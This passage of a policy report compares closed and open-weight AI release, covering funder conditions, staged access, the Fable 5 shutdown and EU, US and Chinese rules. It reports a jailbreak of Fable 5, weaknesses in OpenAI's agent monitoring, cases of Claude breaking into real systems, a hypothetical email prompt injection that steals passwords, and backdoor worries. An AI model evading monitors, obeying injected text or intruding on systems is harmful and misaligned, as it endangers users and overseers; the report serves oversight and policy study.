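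| Training away from a subject during pre-training | About 2% more training steps | Teams that pre-train, but only as an experiment |
| One fine-tuning attack on the team's own model | 34 GPU-hours, or about £100 | Almost any team |
| Worst-case test like OpenAI's | Attacker's budget of at least $1 million | Large companies and government institutes |
| Two-week delay | Little computing, but outside testers' time | Any team that can find testers |

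These figures leave out staff, who may cost more than the computing. The *Deep Ignorance* team had specialists from a government institute, donated processors and a $476,000 contract for its pre-training runs. A volunteer group repeating the work would need similar help, though it could reuse the published filter.

A funder could save money by filtering a large dataset once and sharing the result with every project it supports. EuroHPC's machines already hold shared copies of OpenEuroLLM's data, so offering a filtered version would be a small additional step. The *Deep Ignorance* filter was built for English, so fluent speakers of other languages would need to adapt and check it for a European dataset. The funder should keep the removed documents private, as O'Brien and colleagues did, because they would give an attacker ready-made training material.

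Funders could also pay specialists to run the tests. UK AISI and CAISI have the staff and experience, and a small team could send them its model a few weeks before release. If the model is much weaker than those already public, the testers could stop after a quick comparison of abilities in biology and hacking. A team building a library finder on an existing model shouldn't have to pay for a biological risk assessment. Much more thorough testing should be expected when a team fine-tunes a strong model for security work, even if its grant is small.

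As a condition of a grant, a funder could reasonably require four things of teams whose models might add to these risks:

- a public description of what the team filtered out and why
- at least one tampering test, with any dangerous details sent privately to a government institute
- a short notice period before the weights go online
- a licence that lets outside researchers test the model's safeguards in good faith

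The last condition would fix a problem that Casper and colleagues found with some major open-weight developers, whose terms put legal obstacles in the way of safety research. The funder should provide extra GPU-hours for the tests so that teams don't have to take them from training. The funder should also say in advance what result would delay or stop a release, and who would decide. Otherwise a team could get an alarming result and publish the weights anyway.

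Requiring a model to be impossible to misuse would be a mistake, because no developer can meet that condition. Very strict conditions could also drive capable teams to private donors who require no tests. If a stronger model is already available to download, blocking the release of a weaker, publicly funded one does little to protect anyone. The case for delaying release is strongest when a publicly funded model would be the first open model to reach a dangerous level of ability.

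## How closed developers control release

The developer of a closed model can give access to a few users first, add more as it learns what they do with the model, and end access at any time. A public funder that approves the release of a model's weights can't undo the release once the weights are published.

### A scale of release

Irene Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) places the ways of releasing a model on a six-level scale. The scale includes models that nobody outside the developer can download, whereas White and colleagues' classes compare what developers publish.

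| Level | What outsiders get | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing | A model still in internal testing |
| Staged release | More capable versions, or wider access, over time | GPT-2 in 2019 |
| Hosted access | A website or app | ChatGPT |
| Cloud or API access | A way for their own programs to send requests | GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | The weights | Kimi K3 |
| Fully open | The weights, code and data | Olmo 3 |

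Solaiman had worked on the release of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. OpenAI announced the model in February 2019 but published only the smallest version, with 124 million parameters, because it feared that people would use GPT-2 to produce fake news and spam in bulk. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. In the meantime, researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate how credible the model's text was. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10 and the next largest 6.72, so releasing the full model seemed to add little risk. OpenAI also reported no strong evidence of misuse.

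Delaying the full GPT-2 model had limited value by the time OpenAI released it, because two recent graduates had already trained a copy and published it in August, using about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. OpenAI also couldn't reverse any stage of the release, because it had published the weights. Closed developers now usually stage a release by giving more users access, which they can later withdraw.

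### The steps of a closed release

A closed release begins with the developer's own tests. OpenAI sets two levels of danger, High and Critical, tests its models against them and decides what to do about the results. Before launching GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model for security work, in August 2026, the company concluded that the model's hacking ability was High but not Critical, according to its *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026).

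Selected outsiders then test the model. Before Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June, the US government, UK AISI, private testing groups and the company's own staff spent thousands of hours trying to get past its safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). They found no universal jailbreak (a way of prompting the model that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities), though Anthropic expects someone will eventually find one.

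If the model is unusually dangerous, the developer may next offer it only to vetted customers. The developer adds filters and monitoring when it opens the model to everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company set Fable 5's filters to block many requests that were probably harmless. Someone who gets slightly past a filter this broad usually reaches only harmless material.

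This caution also burdens legitimate customers. Suppose customers send a million requests, of which 100 are harmful. A filter that stops 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest will stop 99 harmful requests and about 10,000 harmless ones. For Fable 5, Anthropic also keeps customers' data for 30 days so its staff can study attacks that got through. Anthropic admits that this policy has put it at some disadvantage with customers, and a hospital or ministry with confidential records may be unable to accept it.

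After launch, the developer can change the filters or the model without any action by its users. It can also retire the model, usually with some notice. OpenAI has told customers that it will retire one version of its older security model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, on 1 February 2027. Anyone who has built a product on that version has to switch by then.

### Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted its model Claude Mythos Preview to organisations defending important software, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations also got access, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*. Anthropic charged $25 per million tokens sent to the model and $125 per million tokens it produced,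 but promised up to $100 million in free usage and $4 million to open-source security organisations.

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care, all of which had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. For most partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing the first few users by how many people an attack could affect is sensible, but it leaves out small hospitals that run old software. They benefit only if their suppliers find the flaws, write the fixes and deliver them.

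Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) acknowledges that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will probably need such tools, while the programme had reached about 200. Anthropic also wrote that it did not have safeguards good enough for a general release of these abilities, and that it knew of no other developer that did. A week later it released Fable 5 to the public with filters that blocked a lot of legitimate security work. Its safeguards were apparently now strong enough for release, but still imprecise.

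The restriction gave defenders a head start of at most about seven months. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months. In early November, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which did about as well as Mythos Preview's successor, Mythos 5, on three of UK AISI's simulated networks. The partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June, so the head start was valuable, but many organisations will not have installed all the fixes.

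### OpenAI's checks on users

In February 2026 OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber, which relaxed some safeguards for people who had verified their identity. In April it expanded the scheme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. It also offered the most thoroughly vetted users GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model that refused fewer requests. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes this as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who uses them.

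Since August the scheme has had two tiers. Daybreak Blue removes some of the filters around OpenAI's general models for approved defenders, who might be studying malware or checking a fix. Daybreak Red adds models trained for security work, for customers who need to build attacks to test their own defences.

OpenAI tested its models on a set of advanced requests, such as building a chain of attacks or getting around a login. GPT-5.6 Sol, its general model, completed 1.5% of them with ordinary safeguards and 2.0% with Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available through Daybreak Red, completed 95%. Blue barely raises the completion rate because the general model is still trained to refuse these requests. Protection against the most dangerous uses therefore depends almost entirely on how well OpenAI vets applicants for Red.

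OpenAI has since become stricter with its newest models. At the end of November, GPT-6.2 kept its standard safeguards for Blue users. Individuals could apply only for Blue, while Red was for approved organisations. On 5 November, OpenAI announced a still more capable security model in *GPT-6 Cyber*. Even organisations with Red need separate approval to use it, which a commercial contract doesn't guarantee. Approved customers can connect only from internet addresses they have registered, and they may not resell access or build the model into a product for others.

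These checks connect each request to a known customer, which should deter some misuse and makes it easier to trace. But they give one company a lot of discretion. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) promised "clear, objective criteria" and argued against deciding centrally who may defend themselves. The current criteria include an applicant's ability to strengthen the wider field of cybersecurity, which is a matter of judgement. A volunteer who maintains a widely used open-source program may need Red more than many companies do, but can't apply alone. OpenAI has helped such volunteers by offering free security scans to more than 1,000 open-source projects.

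### How Fable 5 went offline

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. The two share the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the general public and Mythos 5 only to a small number of Glasswing partners. On 12 June, it received a US government order under export control law that prohibited any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, from using either model. The prohibition included Anthropic's foreign employees.

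Anthropic could not reliably check customers' nationality as they logged in, so it cut off access for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had got past Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic tested other models and found that many weaker ones could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested could write the same demonstration, including Kimi K2.7, from a family whose weights Moonshot publishes. If Anthropic is right, the jailbreak added almost no risk, and the order removed a capability that people could already get by downloading another model.

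Nearly all of this account comes from Anthropic, which had a commercial reason to play down the problem. The government's letter gave no details of its concern, so outsiders could not judge whether officials knew of something worse. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block an unsafe release, but wants the law to set out a transparent process based on technical facts.

Over the next two weeks, Anthropic worked with the government and Amazon and trained a new filter. Anthropic reports that the filter blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, and that CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and considered them extremely strong. The new filter also interrupts ordinary coding work more often. When it blocks a request, Fable 5 passes the request to an older model, Opus 4.8.

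On 26 June the government let a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the export controls on 30 June after a Commerce Department review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Fable 5 returned on 1 July, nearly three weeks after it became unavailable. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards.

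The dispute was harder to settle because the industry had no agreed way to measure how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic is now drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would measure how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it unlocks, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could discover it. The Amazon technique would score low on the first measure, at least by Anthropic's tests. A shared scale might have allowed the government to request a better filter while the model stayed online.

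There is no good evidence that the shutdown drove users to open models. Anthropic published no figures on where its customers went. Fable 5 had been available for only three days, so few customers can have come to depend on it, and switching to Opus 4.8 was easier than setting up an open model. Mozilla's figures show heavy use of open models on OpenRouter in August, but they don't show how much of that use was due to the shutdown and how much to price and quality.

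For governments outside the United States, though, the case makes the fear of losing access to foreign AI much more concrete. A European ministry using Fable 5 would have lost it in one evening because of a decision it had no part in. If the ministry had been running an open model on its own machines, the order could not have switched it off. But that independence would have been dangerous if the jailbreak had been as serious as the US government apparently feared.

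### What outsiders can check

Most researchers can only send requests to a closed model and read its replies. Checking a developer's claims about safety requires more access, which the developer has to grant. METR, a non-profit that assesses the risks of advanced AI, published three reviews in autumn 2026 that show how much the amount of access matters.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal version of that report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or removed parts of it, but removed nothing. The reviewers agreed that the risk of catastrophe was probably low, but did not think the report's evidence was good enough to rule out misalignment, in which a model acts against its makers' intentions. The public version was also too reassuring, because it left out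 some examples that made Anthropic's monitoring look weaker.

Reviewers learned more at OpenAI, where METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, each placed one person for three weeks in July and August. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, Rein and Kaufman (2026) describe having access to the company's code, its internal documents and the settings of the system that monitors its AI agents. They also interviewed about a dozen staff. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report, and the company removed details of one weakness from the public account.

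*Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the reviewers worked under escort on OpenAI's computers, which stayed on its premises. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected the safeguards it was using, but they have not checked the fixes. They also could not determine whether any agent had exploited one gap in the monitoring. They were able to establish that the system had weaknesses, but even with this much access, they had to rely on OpenAI for part of what happened before and after their visit.

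For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, Anthropic shared extensive private data as well as its internal report. Anthropic could still remove confidential information, but METR could reveal that it had done so and whether the missing material mattered to the conclusions. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought the mid-July models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

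That finding came almost four months after the date it concerned, too late to affect the launch of those models. In October, a few weeks before METR published the review, Anthropic gave METR's researchers the same access to internal systems as its own employees, according to *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026). This could make later reviews quicker, but METR's access still depends on an agreement with the company it is assessing.

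Outside reviewers can also improve a developer's searches. In July Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of tests and found three cases in which Claude had broken into other organisations' real systems. A testing partner had accidentally left the models connected to the internet. While collecting records for METR in August, Anthropic noticed that it had missed some, and found a fourth case from January. It then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The developer of an open model could not search everyone's use of it like this. But Anthropic took seven months to discover the January case, and the organisation affected depended on Anthropic to tell it.

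Independent researchers get none of this access, and may break a company's terms of use by testing its safeguards. They risk losing their accounts or being sued. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers offer a legal safe harbour, a promise not to punish researchers who follow agreed rules and act in good faith. It also proposes a standard form for reporting faults and a central system for sending each report to every developer it may concern, because the same trick often works on several models.

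Anthropic's new reporting programme for Fable 5 accepts jailbreaks related to hacking, a much narrower range than Longpre and colleagues have in mind. Someone who found that the model gave dangerous medical advice would need another way to report it. Researchers who download an open model have no account for the developer to suspend, although some licences restrict what they may test.

### A fault found a month after launch

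Suppose an outside researcher finds that a certain sentence hidden in an email makes an AI agent send its user's passwords to a stranger. The agent's model has been available for a month.

If the model is closed, the researcher reports the fault to the developer, and for some time they may be the only two parties who know about it. The developer can search its records for the sentence. With a 30-day limit on keeping records, like Anthropic's, those records would go back almost to the launch, so the developer could find most of the victims and warn them. It could block the sentence with a filter within days, then retrain the model. Everyone who uses the developer's own service would get the filter at once, but cloud companies that also offer the model might take longer to add it.

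Customers can't do any of this themselves. If the developer thinks the fault is minor or is slow to respond, customers can only stop using the model. They also can't tell whether retraining has removed the fault or a filter is hiding it, so a slightly different prompt might still trigger it.

Now suppose the model is open and publicly funded, like OpenEuroLLM's Prelude. The researcher can tell the maintainers privately, but the maintainers have no list of who has downloaded the model. They also have no records of its use, so nobody knows how many passwords have been stolen. To warn users, the maintainers have to publish a notice, which criminals can read too.

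Outsiders can help much more with the repair. Prelude's builders saved a checkpoint about every 20 billion tokens, or roughly 500 over the whole run. If the fault first appeared during pre-training and then persisted, a researcher could test the middle checkpoint, discard the half that could not contain the starting point, and repeat. About nine tests would locate it:

2^9 = 512

The researcher could then examine the text the model learned from just before the fault appeared. A fault from post-training would need a different search, but the public code and data would help with that too.

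The computing for a repair can cost as little as £12, the price of the four GPU-hours needed to fine-tune a model of Prelude's size on 100 million tokens. Most of the cost is paying people to write the training examples and check that the repair hasn't damaged anything else. If the grant has ended, the maintainers may have nobody to do this work. Another university or company could make the repair without asking permission, which is impossible with a closed model.

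Users have to install the repaired version of a model. Some services will do so within hours, but a forgotten copy in a hospital may never be updated. Anyone who fine-tuned the original model for another language or profession must repeat that work on the new version or apply the repair separately. Any smaller, lower-precision copies need replacing too.

| | Closed model | Publicly funded open model |
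|---|---|---|
| Who learns of the fault | The developer first, and others if it or the researcher tells them | The maintainers, then anyone who reads their notice |
| Who can look for past victims | The developer, in its records | Each user or hosting company, if it kept records |
| Who can repair it | Only the developer | The maintainers or anyone else with the skills |
| Who can check the repair | Mostly the developer and testers it has chosen | Anyone |
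| Which copies stay faulty | Usually none in use, once every service has the repair | Old and adapted copies that nobody has updated |

Criminals would keep using any old version that suited them, but a public funder can narrow the gap with closed models for honest users. It can pay for an official hosted copy, which the maintainers could repair immediately, and for a mailing list to warn other users of serious faults. It could also set aside a few hundred GPU-hours and some staff time for repairs after the main grant ends.

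## Rules that treat open releases differently

A funder can set conditions only for the models it pays for. Most open models come from companies that take no public money, so a government that wants to influence how they are released has to use general law or persuasion. The European Union, the United States and China all have rules or draft rules that are more lenient on open releases in some respects, but they differ on how powerful a model can be before it loses that treatment.

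### The EU's exemption

The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024. It places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, meaning whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and makes it available in the EU under their own name. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) normally count a model as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The Commission raised this threshold after a public consultation, because academic groups and non-profits had built the smaller models on its list purely for research.

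Reaching the 10^23 FLOP threshold takes about 71,000 GPU-hours on H100-class processors, so a team that pre-trained a model with a single UK Builder Fund award would normally fall outside these rules. Marin's Snowball, which used about 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP, falls just within them.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* sets out what providers have to do. Those who release a model openly escape three of the ordinary duties, unless the model poses "systemic risk", the Act's term for the dangers of the most advanced models:

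| Duty | Closed model | Open model that qualifies | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Documentation for companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| A representative in the EU, if the provider is based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| A policy for complying with copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A public summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
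| Safety testing, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

The EU AI Act requires providers to keep up-to-date technical documentation of a model's architecture, training, test results, and computing and energy use. It exempts open developers from this because people can examine a published model for themselves. But weights reveal little about the training data, so open developers must still publish a summary of that data. They must also identify and respect copyright owners' reservations of rights against text and data mining.

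The exemption helps the most open developers least. Ai2 publishes the data, code and checkpoints of its Olmo models, so it has already done most of the documentation. A company that uploads only weights and a short description saves much more work. For an American non-profit such as Marin, the most useful part is probably not having to appoint a representative in Europe.

### What counts as open

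A provider qualifies only if the licence lets anyone obtain, use, modify and share the model, and if the weights, architecture and usage information are public. The Act does not require the provider to publish the training code or data. The provider of an open-weight model under the MIT licence can therefore qualify even though the model falls well short of the Open Source AI Definition.

The European Commission is stricter about commercial terms. A licence does not qualify for the exemption if it allows only research or non-commercial use, or if it requires large users to get separate permission. Meta's Llama licences do not qualify for the second reason, because companies with more than 700 million monthly users have to ask Meta for a licence. The EU's Large AI Grand Challenge let its winners forbid commercial use, so a winner who did so would have lost the exemption.

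Charging for access also disqualifies a model, as does offering it only on the provider's own website alongside paid advertisements. The Commission treats collecting users' personal data the same way, unless the provider needs the data purely for security. For safety reasons, a developer may check who is downloading a model, as long as the checks do not unfairly exclude people, for example because of their country of origin.

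Restrictions on dangerous uses are harder to judge. The guidelines allow licences to reasonably restrict uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, as long as the restrictions are proportionate and do not single out particular users. BLOOM might therefore qualify under EU law, even though its licence is too restrictive to meet the Open Source Initiative's definition.

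BLOOM also shows that it can be hard to identify the provider of a community project's model. Training it took about 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP, enough for it to count as a general-purpose model. Providers of such models released before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. When a consortium releases a model, the Commission usually treats the coordinator as the provider. For OpenEuroLLM, that would probably be Charles University. BigScience was never a legal entity, so the Commission would have to decide whether Hugging Face, which employed many of the organisers, was responsible for BLOOM. Hosting someone else's model does not by itself make a website the provider.

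### Where the exemption ends

The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its training has taken more than 10^25 FLOP, or about 7 million GPU-hours on H100-class processors. The exemption for open models does not apply above that level. Its rationale is that openness makes a model easier to inspect, which justifies waiving paperwork but not safety testing. Publishing the weights does not reduce a dangerous ability, and they cannot be withdrawn if the release proves to be a mistake.

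The usual formula, C = 6ND, gives a rough idea of which models cross the line. Take a dense model, meaning one that uses all its parameters for every token, with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

6 × (400 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

The model is well over the line, so its provider has every duty in the table. A mixture-of-experts model with the same total number of parameters might use only 40 billion of them for each token:

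6 × (40 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP

The developer of this model could train it on nearly three times as much text before reaching the 10^25 FLOP threshold. Marin's 535-billion-parameter model took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. EUROPA, the winner of the EU's frontier contest, would cross the threshold only if it put most of its estimated computing award into one model.

The difference between the two examples is partly justified, because a model trained with a tenth of the computation will usually be less capable. But developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same computation, so the models that fall below a fixed threshold get stronger every year. The Commission concedes that training computation is an imperfect measure. It can adjust the threshold, and can designate a model below 10^25 as posing systemic risk if the model is as capable as the most advanced ones.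 A panel of scientific experts can alert it to such models.

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching 10^25 FLOP in training or learning that it will. A team that has settled on its model size and dataset can calculate this before training starts. The provider may argue that its model is less capable than expected for that amount of computation. If the Commission disagrees, the extra duties apply from when the model crossed the threshold.

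Some of these duties suit open models badly. A provider has to report serious incidents, but gets no records from the copies people run privately. It also has to protect the weights from theft, which matters only until it releases them. Testing and risk reduction fit much better, because a provider can do both before release. OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss is a good example of how to do the testing.

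### Adapted models in the EU

Most people who work on open models adapt existing ones, and the EU regulates almost none of them as providers. Someone who modifies a model normally becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third as much computation as training the original did.

Prelude 9B was trained on about 10 trillion tokens. Fine-tuning it on 100 million tokens takes a hundred-thousandth of the original computation. A company would become a provider only if it trained the model on more than 3.3 trillion tokens, a third of the original amount. Anyone who cannot find or estimate how much computation the original training took uses a limit of a third of 10^23 FLOP instead, or a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original model poses systemic risk. The lower limit equals about 24,000 GPU-hours, more than any single Builder Fund project receives.

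A modifier who crosses the limit has to document only the changes and the new data. If the model poses systemic risk, the modifier also takes on the full safety duties.

This rule spares small developers a lot of pointless work, but it measures the wrong thing for safety. Tests of tampering have shown that a few minutes of fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals. Someone who stripped the safeguards from a very capable model and uploaded the result would normally have no duties as a provider, although that change could increase the risk far more than training the model on a trillion tokens of legal documents. The one-third figure is only an indication of what the Commission ultimately considers, which is whether a modification significantly changes a model's abilities or systemic risk. The Commission could therefore treat such an uploader as a provider, but a small developer cannot tell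 from the guidelines when it would.

A developer outside the EU can clearly prohibit the use of its model in the EU. If another company nevertheless puts the model into a product and sells it there, that company becomes the model's provider. It may then be unable to write the required summary of the training data, which it has never seen, so it should read the licence before starting work.

The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice makes the final decision on what the Act means. But the guidelines show how the Commission will enforce the Act, and the Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2026.

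### The American order

The United States has no comparable law for general-purpose models. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It concerns AI's ability to hack rather than AI risk in general. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the order treats AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack.

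The order tells federal agencies to develop classified tests of models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, then decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers may ask the government to assess a model, and may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before offering it to other trusted partners. They may also work with officials to choose those partners, such as operators of important infrastructure.

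All of this is voluntary. The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises requiring a licence or approval to publish a model. The order does not mention open models, but its procedure assumes a staged release. Developers of open models often skip the trusted-partner stage, although Z.ai's two-week delay before releasing GLM-5.3 shows that they can include it.

The agencies had 60 days to design the details. On 5 August, Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that the resulting framework would exempt open-source and open-weight models, and that officials would focus on leading American developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. They did not say that the exemption was limited to American open models. Their sources were three unnamed people familiar with the policy, and the White House had not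 published the framework.

The White House announced another executive order and an accord with industry on 29 September. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. The September measures did not publicly settle what happens to open models. Two weeks later, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that the framework was still unpublished and that it was unclear which models it covered. Conner calls it a "de facto" licensing system, which is hard to reconcile with the June order's promise not to create one. Developers can hardly plan around an unpublished rule, and small teams are less likely than OpenAI to have contacts who can explain it to them.

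### Whether to exempt open models from testing

The exemption has practical reasons behind it. In the summer of 2026, the best open models were still some months behind the best closed ones, so a government with few testers could reasonably start with the closed models. Volunteers and university teams would struggle with a classified process, and a month's delay could use up a third of a three-month computing grant. Officials can also test an open model without its developer's help once the weights are public, as CAISI has done with several Chinese models.

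But testing after publication comes too late to change the release. Nobody could withdraw an open model the way Anthropic withdrew Fable 5, so the exemption removes early testing from the models that need it most. Defenders would also lose the head start the order is meant to give them.

The capability gap has also become a weaker excuse since Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 in some of UK AISI's hacking tests. Kimi's Chinese developer, Moonshot, might refuse to join an American programme, but the joint British and American tests of Kimi K3 show that early testing of a foreign open model is at least possible.

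The order's threshold makes the exemption largely unnecessary. A library finder or a 9-billion-parameter language model would have far less hacking ability than a covered frontier model, so its developer would have nothing to submit. The exemption therefore matters only for open models capable enough to be covered, and for them a month of confidential testing seems a small burden. Since the programme is voluntary, the government could offer open developers the same testing and let them decline. A small team that had unexpectedly built a very capable model would benefit from free help from specialists.

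### The argument over restriction

The White House was deciding this during a public argument about Chinese models. Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 in mid-July, and some policymakers in Washington raised the possibility of a crackdown on Chinese AI (Shepard, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi*). On 24 July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other companies and organisations published their letter defending open weights. Arcee AI and Reflection AI, which are both working with the US energy laboratories on open models, were among the first to sign.

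According to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), Google and OpenAI joined the letter over the following weekend, although they sell mostly closed models, but Anthropic did not. Nvidia then launched an alliance to promote open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities". The letter doesn't name China or Moonshot. It asks policymakers to provide computing time for start-ups and researchers, pay for shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions".

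The signatories are frank about the main danger. They accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", and explain why:

> Once released, the weights are beyond the original developer's control

They add that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They respond that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. The Fable 5 withdrawal supports the second point. The first also has some merit, but attackers can use the same open models at once.

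The comparison with open-source software is less convincing. The letter says the open-source movement showed that openness can be more secure than secrecy. But nobody can read a model's weights the way they read source code, and a correction does not reach every copy. Outside researchers can still find many faults in an open model, so the comparison is a better argument for testing models than for releasing them untested.

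The Microsoft letter also defends distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's outputs. Developers of small models depend on it. The signatories want narrow legal remedies against companies that unlawfully extract value from closed models, because a broad ban would also cover ordinary research. Distillation was under debate in July because the US science adviser had accused Moonshot of training on Claude's answers.

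Five days after the industry letter, Senator Tom Cotton, who chairs the Senate's intelligence committee, wrote to the US commerce secretary. Cotton (2026) wants the government to stop all its contractors from using Chinese models. The Department of War already bars its agencies and contractors from using DeepSeek. Cotton also calls for strict export controls on advanced chips and for an American "open AI ecosystem" to rival China's. Like the industry letter, he supports American open models, and he objects to models because of where they come from.

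His main worry is that a Chinese model could contain a backdoor that an audit would miss. The experiments with poisoned data make this plausible. A cautious rule makes sense for software in weapons or power stations, even without a confirmed case. It makes less sense for a contractor that uses a Chinese model to summarise public documents on its own computers.

Cotton also cites an estimate that nearly 80% of American start-ups build applications on Chinese models. Ramaswamy and Perault gave a similar figure only for developers who build with open tools, a much smaller group. The broader estimate probably exaggerates how much American companies depend on Chinese models.

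A ban would be hard to apply to adapted models. Cotton points out that the coding tool Cursor, which defence contractors use, includes an agent based on Kimi. An American company may have trained a Chinese model further, renamed it and passed it on to others who adapted it again. Fine-tuning can leave a backdoor in place, so treating the result as American would be risky. Treating every model derived from a Chinese one as Chinese would require contractors to trace each model's origins, which many model cards leave out. A small American developer that builds on Qwen could lose its government customers without doing anything wrong.

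The Business Software Alliance raised the subject again in an appeal to lawmakers on 2 December, a month after Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The trade group emphasised that open-weight models benefit companies in many industries, partly by lowering costs, Dille reported. Lower costs are a good reason to reject a general ban, but they do not resolve Cotton's concern about backdoors. A rule limited to sensitive government work would preserve most of the savings.

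### China's draft export controls

The Chinese government is considering export controls on the models that worry Cotton. On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to China's export control list, 23 of them in AI. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) describes the proposal as Beijing's latest attempt to limit transfers of tools it considers vital to national security.

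Part of the background to the draft is Meta's agreed takeover of Manus, a start-up that developed an AI agent in China and moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. Chinese regulators blocked the deal in April 2026. 荣 (2026) explains in the Chinese magazine article *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* that the draft mainly restricts transfers of ownership, licences to foreign companies and the installation of unpublished models abroad.

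Under the draft, a developer would need permission to export a large model that meets any one of several conditions. The main ones are training with at least 10^26 FLOP, having at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranking among the ten most capable models in the world. The computing threshold is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk, but the parameter threshold would include some models that fall below the EU's. For example, a mixture-of-experts model with 2 trillion parameters, of which 40 billion were active for each token, would take only 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP to train on 15 trillion tokens. It would need a Chinese export licence despite being below the EU's threshold.

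China's technology export controls are much looser for open releases. They do not apply to technology already made public through open-source release or academic papers. For new open releases, the Ministry of Commerce proposes automatic licences, which would in practice let developers export as soon as they had filed the paperwork, according to its spokesperson in 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). The spokesperson said the government wants to encourage open-source AI.

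According to 荣, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max both exceed the limit of 2 trillion parameters, but the restrictions have no practical effect on their open versions because anyone can already download them. The same is true of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters but meets the ranking condition. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 also exceeds the limit, but it is a closed model, so the restrictions do affect it.

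A Chinese company could still sell access to a restricted model through a website, an app or an online service, because the model would stay in China. Installing the model for a customer abroad would normally need a licence, although the company might get an automatic one for its own overseas cloud, according to 第一财经's *商务部：有关措施正式实施后 绝大部分人工智能技术仍可以自由出口* (2026). The control is therefore stricter for unpublished weights than for published ones. For example, a company that wanted to give a foreign hospital a private copy might find it easier to publish the model.

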